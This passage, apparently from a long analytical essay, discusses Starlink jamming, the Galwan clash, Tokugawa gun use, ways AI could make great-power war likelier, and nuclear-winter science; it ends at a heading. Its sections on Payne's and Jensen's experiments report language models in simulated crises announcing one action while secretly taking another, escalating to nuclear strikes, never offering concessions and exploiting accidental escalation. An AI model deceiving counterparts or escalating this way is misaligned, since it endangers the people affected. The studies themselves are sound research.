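Russia can't turn Starlink off, so it has to jam the service one area at a time. Reuters reported on the effort in July in *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026). Mukhina (2026) reports in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* that by November Russia was fielding more jammers and camouflaging them. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, told Mukhina that each jammer covers about 25 square kilometres and shows drone crews where to look.

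That figure allows a rough estimate of what it would take to black out the whole front. Myre gives the front's length as more than 700 miles. A band along it 10 miles wide, the narrowest that Myre mentions, covers about 18,000 square kilometres, so the number of jammers needed is at least

18,000 ÷ 25 = 720

The number doubles at a width of 20 miles. Russia doesn't need to cover everything, since a few jammers around a bridge or a depot may protect it well enough. But the Ukrainians can track down and attack any jammer by its transmissions, so maintaining a complete blackout would be a constant struggle.

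An EMP from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground could reach a whole region at once, and it would damage circuits rather than drown out signals as jamming does. Neither optical fibre nor AI would save a drone whose computer had burned out. This is the strongest part of Christie's case, but it also has the least evidence, and the war in Ukraine provides little because nobody has used such a weapon there. Even after an EMP, both sides would need to run out of shielded and stored equipment before they were down to rifles, and how fast they could replace it depends on their power grids and chip supplies.

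### The Galwan clash

Armies sometimes hold back weapons that work. On the night of 15 June 2020, soldiers from India and China, which both have nuclear weapons, fought in the Galwan Valley, in the Himalayan region of Ladakh. According to Dawn's *Fists, stones and clubs*, they used fists, rocks wrapped in barbed wire and clubs studded with nails, which is close to the literal wording of the saying.

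India and China have never agreed on their border, and their troops patrol either side of the Line of Actual Control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the standoff to April 2020, when China moved troops from an exercise in Tibet towards the line. The Stimson Center notes that nobody had died or fired a shot in the border dispute since 1975, partly because of agreements the two governments made in 1993, 1996 and 2013.

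The 1996 agreement explains why Indian and Chinese soldiers used clubs. Article VI, as quoted by Firstpost, says that neither side shall "open fire" within two kilometres of the line. It also bans blasting and hunting with guns or explosives there, so its drafters seem to have been worried about accidents as well as attacks. South China Morning Post's *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks* mentions an exception for training on shooting ranges, and a promise by both sides to limit troops and major weapons near the line.

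The same agreement says that neither side shall use its military capability against the other. The men at Galwan surely broke that rule by beating soldiers to death with clubs, though they kept the specific rule about guns. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that Indian soldiers were carrying guns that night but didn't fire them because of long-standing practice under agreements from 1996 and 2005.

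India acknowledged 20 deaths, including that of a commanding officer, and Liu adds that 76 Indian soldiers were injured. China gave no figure at first, then acknowledged four deaths in February 2021. Some outside estimates of the Chinese toll are much higher.

The rule about guns weakened afterwards. India let its commanders authorise firearms in exceptional circumstances, and in September 2020 somebody fired warning shots, with each army blaming the other. A year after the clash, Banerjee wrote that it had nullified all the border pacts since 1993. Both sides had deployed jets, artillery, missiles and drones, and talks on pulling back had broken down. But the pacts still had some force. When soldiers clashed again in December 2022, at Yangtse in the eastern part of the border, they fought hand to hand. In October 2024 the two governments reached an arrangement on patrols.

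Soldiers at Galwan didn't use their guns because a gunfight could have led to a war that neither government wanted. Once a great-power war has started, that reason mostly no longer applies. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States still didn't wage gas warfare against one another, despite holding large stocks of poison gas, because each expected the others to reply in kind. But they used nearly every other weapon they had. Such restraint can keep one kind of weapon out of a large war, but it is very hard to imagine it reducing armies to clubs.

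### Tokugawa Japan and the guns it kept

Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, claimed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan had once chosen to go back to simpler weapons. As Kirkus Reviews summarised the book, guns had beaten swords in Japan by 1575, and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's. After 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for more than two hundred years, until an American fleet under Matthew Perry arrived. Perrin thought they had seen that better weapons killed faster and lowered human dignity. In a passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation, he offered Japan as a model for people trying to control nuclear weapons.

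Historians of Japan have mostly rejected this. Enomoto (2018) sets out their objections, which rest on surviving gun registers, in an article that shares Perrin's title, *Giving Up the Gun*. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the local lord counted 1,630 guns among villagers in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, nearly one for every two homes, and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while warriors owned only 200.

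Villagers and the warrior class both kept their guns. Villagers used them mainly to hunt and to keep boar and deer off the crops. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became part of ceremony for the warrior class.

Perrin's claim about manufacture has better support. Output in Sakai, a gunmaking centre, reached 3,883 guns in 1653 and had dropped to about 500 or fewer by around 1700. Historians disagree about the reason. The blogger lupusyonderboy quotes two of them in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Peter Lorge thinks that Japan's gunpowder revolution was "rendered irrelevant by peace". Alexander Astroth thinks that the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had united the country, deliberately shut the industry down so that rival lords couldn't rearm. These explanations are fairly compatible, since the shogunate could control gunmakers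 because it had won the civil wars, and its controls made another civil war less likely.

The registers show that people had many guns, yet they hardly ever shot one another. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Villagers did bring guns to protests, but they fired them as signals. The threat of punishment also helped. A government order of 1610 threatened death for everyone in a village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. The major exception was the uprising of 1637 and 1638, when rebels and government troops both shot to kill. The restraint resembled Galwan's in one respect, because people had weapons but chose not to use them while the other side did the same.

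Japan therefore stayed at level 3 for over two centuries without improving, rather than falling to level 2. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by the 1640s, but flintlocks never replaced the older matchlocks, and Japan was far behind by the time foreign warships appeared. When order weakened in the nineteenth century, villagers began to treat their guns as weapons again.

Perrin's example is also a poor model for World War IV. The shogunate could neglect its guns because it had no serious rival at home and had shut out most foreigners. If one power won a great-power war so completely that it had no serious rival anywhere, weapons might well stagnate, but there would be no organised wars to fight with them. If several rivals survived, any that let its arms industry wither would be as vulnerable as Japan was when Perry arrived.

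## Whether AI makes a great-power war more likely

In the saying about sticks and stones, a great-power war comes first. AI could make such a war more likely in several ways, even if no machine can launch weapons by itself. Commanders could trust false information from a chatbot. Faster weapons and faster planning could leave leaders less time to think. A government could fear that AI will let a rival find or disable its nuclear weapons. A state losing the race to build better AI could attack while it still has some chance of winning a war.

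### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest known case of the first danger dates from the spring of 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military had made plans to intercept it.

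The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which made it look like any other report.

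Officials found the mistake only just before the planned operation, according to the CNN passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). When they looked more closely at the report, they learned that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they stopped the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship sailed on.

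All of this rests on four sources whom CNN didn't name. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's request for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going.

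The claim that the report "almost started a war" has weaker support because it is one source's judgement. For a boarding to lead to war, China would have had to answer with force, and the United States would have had to respond in kind instead of apologising. In a similar case in 1993, which didn't involve AI, American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. A boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous because it would have been done by force and in the middle of a war, but a diplomatic crisis still seems much more likely than a war between China and the United States.

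The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. The commanders seem instead to have trusted the report because of its format, and they could hardly have guarded against a chatbot's errors without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Training people to be sceptical of AI would have helped the analyst but not the commanders, who needed a label on the report or a second analyst to check it.

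The military may be short of people who can do that checking. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching them. The Decoder describes a case in which the American military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one of them was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

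A shortage of checkers matters even if AI makes fewer mistakes than analysts do. The number of false reports that reach commanders is

number of reports × share that are false × share of the false ones that checkers miss

AI could make analysts' reports more reliable on average and still give commanders more false ones to act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts write 1,000 reports a month, that 1 per cent are false, and that checkers miss a tenth of the false ones. One false report gets through each month. Now suppose that AI halves the error rate but lets the analysts write 5,000 reports a month, and that the same checkers, with five times the work, miss three in ten of the false ones. Then 5,000 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 7.5 false reports get through each month.

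### Less time to decide

The officials who stopped the boarding had time to reread the report, and AI could take that time away. Schuler describes a strategy that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, unveiled in January 2026 to make the armed forces "AI-first". It covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

Suppose one side cuts its kill chain from an hour to ten minutes. The other side must be able to respond within ten minutes or risk losing whatever the first side has aimed at. It can do that by automating its warning systems or letting junior officers fire without asking permission. The first side sees this and speeds up again. Each step makes sense as a defence, but both sides end up with less time to notice a mistake.

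In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He also knew the system well and knew it was new, which gave him reason to doubt it and protected him against automation bias. An officer with less time, or with a system that had a long record of being right, might have passed the warning on.

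AI could also give leaders more time to think. If software can check a warning against data from every other sensor in seconds, a president who has fifteen minutes to decide might spend most of that time thinking instead of waiting for analysts. The effect on the risk of war depends on whether governments use the time saved to check the information or to act sooner, and an army at war has a strong motive to act sooner.

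### Nuclear forces that can no longer hide

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back. A state that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once could attack without fear of retaliation, so nuclear powers hide some of theirs on submarines or mobile trucks. AI might find them by searching far more satellite images, sonar recordings and radio signals than people could. An attacker might also disable the weapons without finding them, for instance with a cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders.

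A government that expected a rival's AI to help destroy its weapons could become dangerous even if it did not want war. In a crisis, it might use the weapons before it lost them. It might also send them out of their bases earlier, which looks like preparation for an attack, or order its forces to launch as soon as a warning came in. Fear is enough to cause any of these steps, even if the rival's AI cannot do what the government thinks it can.

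There is good reason to think that the real capability is harder to get than it sounds. Take a state with 100 mobile launchers, and suppose that an attacker can find and destroy each one with a probability of 0.9. On average ten survive, and the chance of destroying all of them, if each succeeds or fails independently, is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

If an attacker has an independent 0.99 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is 0.37. At 0.999 per launcher, it is 0.90. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing until its AI is nearly perfect, and then gains a great deal quickly. The defender can also use AI to design decoys and choose hiding places, and a single missed submarine may carry dozens of warheads.

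The assumption of independence is also a problem for the defender, though. A single flaw in the software that carries launch orders could stop every launcher at once, and a hundred launchers would then be no better than one.

Schuler mentions a small example of what AI can already do in this area. Anthropic, an American AI company, disrupted an Iran-linked user of its Claude models who was building a system to track American naval forces from public information, such as ships' transponder identifiers and commercial satellite images. But missile submarines don't broadcast their positions. A government will also know less about a rival's secret methods for finding them than about projects like this one, so it could easily be more afraid than the facts justify.

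### Attacking before a rival gains a decisive lead

In OscarD's scenario, war begins because a country sees that it is losing the race to superintelligence. Officials already think of AI as a race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the United States to slow development, and that others, including some inside the Trump administration, replied by asking about China. They feared losing a lead they believed was about six months.

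*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate all others, its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper also argues that this threat could keep the peace, because each state would hold back from a bid for dominance if it knew that the others would wreck it. It calls this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

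Critics doubt the comparison with mutual assured destruction. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, so a state might attack too early or be attacked for research it considered harmless. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, after which the attacker would have to strike again at a rival that was now expecting it. Mutual assured destruction discourages both sides from striking first, but the AI version calls for the side that is behind to do so under some conditions, and if the threat failed to deter, carrying it out would mean starting a war.

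How strong the temptation would be depends on what leaders believe. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's lead would prove decisive, *L* the loss if it did, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the cost of the war that the attack would start. A state that waits expects to lose *pL*. A state that attacks expects to lose *C* + (1 − *s*)*pL*, because the attack may fail. Attacking is the better choice only if

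*C* < *s* × *p* × *L*

With invented values of 0.3 for *p* and 0.5 for *s*, attacking makes sense only if the state would lose less than 15 per cent as much from the war as from being overtaken. A war with a nuclear-armed rival could destroy nearly everything, so a leader who cares only about the country's survival should wait. A leader who thinks that the rival's superintelligence would mean permanent subjection, and that the rival wouldn't use its nuclear weapons over a bombed data centre, could apply the same formula and decide to attack.

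Great powers have tolerated rivals acquiring nuclear weapons before, which is some reason to think they would tolerate a rival's lead in AI. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, although some Americans urged it to. It also considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel did bomb nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country could reply with nuclear weapons. A lead in AI might be harder to tolerate, because the country that was behind might not believe it could ever catch up with a superintelligence, whereas it could always build its own bomb a few years later.

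### Payne's simulated crises

Some researchers have tried to find out what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would do or advise in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

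On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced an action and secretly chose its real one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne also added accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with something more violent. These had a small probability, and only the model whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

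At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns without going past nuclear posturing. In 76 per cent of games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which is aimed at the enemy's homeland. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that the accident rule escalated to full strategic war.

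The models were also bad at ending a crisis. None ever picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, including all three cases of full strategic war. Deadlines changed the play of GPT-5.2 the most. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned these strikes into a full nuclear exchange.

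Payne's deadlines set a final turn, known in advance, at which a model that was behind would lose for good. They didn't shorten the time for thinking, so this result isn't evidence that AI becomes reckless when it has less time to decide. It is more relevant to preventive attack, where a state attacks because it believes it will soon lose its last chance. Even there the evidence is limited, because Payne built the deadlines into particular stories, some of them about fear of a first strike or the fall of a regime, and acknowledges that the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from that of the story.

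Some of the aggression also came from the instructions. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But the scenario told the rising power that the opportunity might not come again. A model that repeats this is following its briefing, so its reasoning is weak evidence of anything more.

### Jensen's 151 scenarios

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on more models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation (steps that raise the violence or stakes of a conflict) and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and which real country was making the decision, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each prompt five times,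 for about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or the use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers choosing a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

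The models often gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency seems more worrying than the average rates, because a staff officer would probably ask a question only once. The officer would get one answer with a sensible-looking reason, and no sign that another run might have recommended something very different.

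Across all the models, the nuclear share was also higher when they advised North Korea (31 per cent) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the idea of a strategic strike had a smaller effect. The nuclear share rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant increase for the other five.

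### Why the results differ

Nuclear weapons went off in 95 per cent of Payne's games but in under 2 per cent of the answers that Jensen and colleagues collected. GPT-5.2 was tested in both experiments and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's, so a difference in the models doesn't explain the gap.

Much of the gap comes from counting different things. Payne counted whole games, and a single use was enough to put a game in the total. An average game had about 16 turns with two choices in each, or about 31 choices. If every choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be

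1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

So the counting method alone could turn 2 per cent into nearly 50 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent, which is still several times higher than in the other experiment. This calculation is rough because it treats the choices as independent, when one side is more likely to use a nuclear weapon once the other has.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the experiments were set up. Payne's models were trying to win a game against an opponent who hit back, and they could remember earlier betrayals. The other experiment asked isolated questions, with no opponent, later turns or winner. A real adviser's position would be somewhere between the two, since a crisis unfolds over many decisions but presidents don't usually face a known end point like the game's turn 20.

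Both experiments begin with a crisis already under way, so they can't show how often AI would cause one or measure the overall chance of war. They also leave out the people who would receive the advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the risk from a bad recommendation depends on whether leaders ask for it, believe it and act on it. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so 23 per cent could be higher or lower than what experts would choose. Both papers cite an earlier war game about the United States and China by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which included national security experts but no nuclear options. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the people.

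The experiments do count against the idea that a model will be cautious by default. GPT-5.2 looked almost pacifist in Payne's open-ended games but was far less cautious in games with a deadline, so testing it only in the open-ended games would have been badly misleading.

### How AI could make war less likely

States sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, and better intelligence could prevent some of those wars. A government that can see its neighbour's tanks in their depots has less reason to mobilise its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the US State Department asked the research organisation CNA to study AI and nuclear risk, it wanted to know about possible gains in security as well as dangers. But the same satellites and software that show a rival's tanks at rest might also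 show where it keeps its mobile missiles, which could make a nuclear first strike more tempting even if a surprise invasion became less likely.

AI might also help leaders find a way out of a crisis. Payne suggests that models could play thousands of games to test deterrence arrangements and alliance commitments, if researchers first learn where the models do and don't reason like people. In one game, Claude identified the possibility that both sides were mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. But a model that never proposes a concession would miss many of the ways real crises end. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because the United States secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey.

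The way the question is asked may be part of the problem. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their prompts with an extra option, "None of the above", and asked the models to write their own proposals if they chose it. In 14 of 24 answers on arms control, the models chose this option and proposed conditional cooperation. A leader might get much more useful advice by asking a model for five possible compromises than by asking it how to win.

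Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep their word, this rules out the most frightening possibility, that AI launches their weapons on its own, but it does less to protect leaders from false information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the wider system of sensors and intelligence could give leaders false confidence in what they know. People made every decision about the Chinese ship, from writing the report to preparing the boarding party, so the promised human control would not have changed what happened.

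Some evidence suggests that giving up human control could help deter an attack. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because they left less to human choice. The reasoning goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American theorist of nuclear strategy. An enemy may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over a small ally, but it can't expect restraint from a machine that will fire automatically. Nobody could stop that machine, however, if a false alarm set it off. A state that made its threats this way would face fewer deliberate challenges but a greater risk of accidents, and it would have to abandon its promise of human control. Credible threats didn't reliably keep the peace in Payne's games either. When two copies of Claude played each other, both had a record that made their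 threats credible, but they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

China and the United States have begun to talk about the problem. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The report said the next round would be in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

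The channel could be useful in a case like the ship's. American officials could have asked about the cargo before sending anyone to board, or explained afterwards that a chatbot had misled them. But China would have to believe the explanation. In Payne's games, models that escalated by accident sometimes kept up the pressure and used the other side's alarm to their advantage. A government that suspected its rival of doing this would give little weight to an apology over the phone. The channel will probably work best if the two sides use it for small incidents first and learn when to trust it.

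### Forecasts of a great-power war

Estimates of the overall risk differ widely. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear-risk experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over about twenty years, these estimates come to roughly one chance in 400 and one in 2,000 each year.

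The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, got a much gloomier result when it surveyed strategists and other specialists for its *Global Foresight 2025*. About 40 per cent expected a world war among the great powers within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who thought such a war more likely than not, which is different from the probability they gave it. If every respondent had put the chance at 45 per cent, none would have expected a war.

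The two surveys also covered different events. A great-power war could stay conventional, and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill ten million people without involving the United States, China or Russia. So the forecasts of nuclear catastrophe can't simply replace an estimate of the chance of a great-power war, the first link in the chain, though they are relevant to the second link.

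Neither survey isolates the effect of AI. For now, AI probably adds to the danger, mainly because armed forces are adopting it faster than they are learning to check it, but nobody knows by how much. If, for illustration, the chance of a great-power war were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 18 per cent over twenty years. If AI raised the yearly chance by half, to 1.5 per cent, the twenty-year chance would be about 26 per cent. That increase would be terrible for the world, but it is much smaller than the fivefold gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates.

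## What a nuclear exchange would destroy

A nuclear war between great powers would kill people near the explosions through blast, heat and radiation, and soot from burning cities might then ruin harvests around the world for years. In the worst scenario researchers have modelled in detail, about fifteen times as many people run out of food as die from the bombs. Whether the war would cause a worldwide collapse therefore depends largely on the soot, which is also what scientists disagree about most.

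The US Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the evidence. A committee of scientists traced the effects from the warheads to fires, smoke, climate, living things and society. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its assignment did not cover radioactive fallout. It concluded that uncertainty builds up with each step. Scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but they know much less about how cities burn and how farms and societies would respond.

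### Warheads and targets

Few people have seen real war plans, so estimates of the damage start from informed guesses. The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios, based on published estimates of each country's stockpile. It counted targets as urban if they were in or next to a place with more than 100,000 people.

| Scenario | Warheads | On urban targets |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 |
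| United States and China | 400 | 180 |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 |
| A single demonstration | 1 | 0 |

The committee assumed that each side would use about half its warheads, because some would be in reserve or under maintenance and leaders might stop partway. It warned that the real numbers could be more than twice as high or less than half as high. It also expected pauses after the first explosions. AI that speeds up planning on both sides could shorten those pauses, so more warheads would go off before anyone could negotiate a halt.

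Strikes on cities affect the climate most because cities hold so much burnable material in a small area. The American-Chinese scenario involves a fifth as many warheads as the American-Russian one but nearly half as many urban targets. That war could be larger in future, since China's stockpile of about 500 warheads could reach 1,000 by 2030. None of the scenarios has all three great powers fighting at once.

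### From burning cities to the stratosphere

Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for one to several years and spread around the world. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which carries the soot higher. Researchers therefore describe a nuclear winter by the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere, measured in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

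The amount is roughly

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of burned fuel × share of the soot that gets above the weather

None of these five factors is known precisely. If each could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 in either direction, although some of the errors would probably cancel out. The National Academies committee found that researchers know more about the fuel in forests than in cities. It also noted that nobody understands well how rubble burns after a blast knocks buildings down.

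Direct evidence from burning cities is scarce and old. British bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943, in which many fires merged and drew in wind from every side. A later estimate put the top of its smoke at 9 to 12 kilometres. The height of the smoke over Hiroshima is uncertain. The Nagasaki fire covered only about a quarter of the area of the Hiroshima fire, although the bomb was more powerful. The National Academies committee mentions several possible reasons, including less available fuel, firebreaks, and hills that blocked the heat.

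Forest fires provide better measurements. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, which shows that sunlight can lift smoke far into the stratosphere. But researchers who model nuclear winter estimate that the soot from recent large fires in Canada and Australia was no more than about 0.02 Tg. The smallest war they usually study produces 5 Tg, 250 times as much. The fires therefore can't show how much soot a burning city would send up.

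### The Los Alamos objection

Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, modelled a war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs hit cities in the subtropics. They expected modern cities to contain plenty of fuel for fires and strong sunlight to lift the smoke into the upper stratosphere. Their model predicted years of cooling and reduced rainfall, even though the bombs had less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's nuclear arsenal.

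In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated in detail the fires that the same 100 bombs would start. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations led to a nuclear winter. The cooling was much smaller than in earlier work and was concentrated in the far north.

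Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed in the upper part of the lower atmosphere, and got roughly the same cooling as earlier researchers. So the two groups agree fairly well on how much soot the fires would make and what it would do at high altitude, but disagree about how much would get there. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, attributes their opposite conclusions to how they treat the soot and the kind of fire each expects.

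Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a district with too little fuel for a firestorm. In 2019 the team responded with a simulation that used much more fuel and produced a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 metres a second. The team still expected little soot to reach the stratosphere, so adding fuel doesn't by itself settle the argument.

Moisture may matter as much as fuel. When water vapour in a plume condenses, it releases heat that can lift the smoke several kilometres higher, but the resulting rain can also wash soot out. According to the National Academies committee, most current models of rising smoke can't represent these processes properly, and how much soot the rain removes remains a major unknown.

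A third group got results in between. Wagman and colleagues simulated individual plumes from the same 100-bomb war and put the resulting soot into a climate model in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). ZME Science reports that the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense urban areas burned, and by little or nothing if only suburbs did. If they are right, the climate effects of such a war could depend heavily on which neighbourhoods the bombs hit.

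Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that the disagreement follows institutional interests. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly warned of severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross points out that severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-destructive, an awkward conclusion for institutions that build the weapons. That is a good reason for independent checks, but it doesn't show who is right about the smoke. Wagman's group, which worked at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found that fires in dense cities would cause substantial cooling.

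The Los Alamos result is only weak reassurance about a great-power war. It concerns bombs of 15 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tonnes of TNT), whereas the warheads used on cities in the committee's American-Russian scenario are 100 or 500 kilotons. Larger and more intense fires send smoke higher, so soot might rise higher over Moscow or Chicago than it did over an Indian or Pakistani city in the Los Alamos result.

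Better evidence may come soon. The National Academies committee recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. Ross reports that a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war should publish its findings in 2027. It will be the UN's first study of the environmental effects since 1988.

### How dark and cold it would get

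Model results agree more closely on the effects of soot once it is in the stratosphere. Up to about 5 teragrams, each teragram cuts the sunlight reaching the ground by a global average of about 2.7 watts per square metre. Five teragrams would block about 13.5 watts per square metre, or roughly 7 per cent of the usual amount. Larger quantities block less light per teragram, because soot can't block light that other soot has already absorbed.

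The models disagree more about how long the soot would last. If it disappears at a steady rate, the share left after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/τ)

where τ is the soot's average lifetime. For 5 Tg, Wagman's model gives a lifetime of 2 to 3 years, while the one that Robock's allies and Los Alamos have both used gives about 8. With a lifetime of 2.5 years, 14 per cent of the soot would remain after five years. With a lifetime of 8 years, 54 per cent would. A country with good food reserves might get through two or three bad harvests but not a decade of them.

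In the most extreme scenario that researchers commonly model, 150 Tg of soot cools the world's farmland by nearly 15 °C at the worst point. During the last ice age, the whole planet was about 5 °C colder than now. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the ice-age figure includes the oceans, which cool less than land, but land temperatures are the ones that affect crops.

### Five billion people without food

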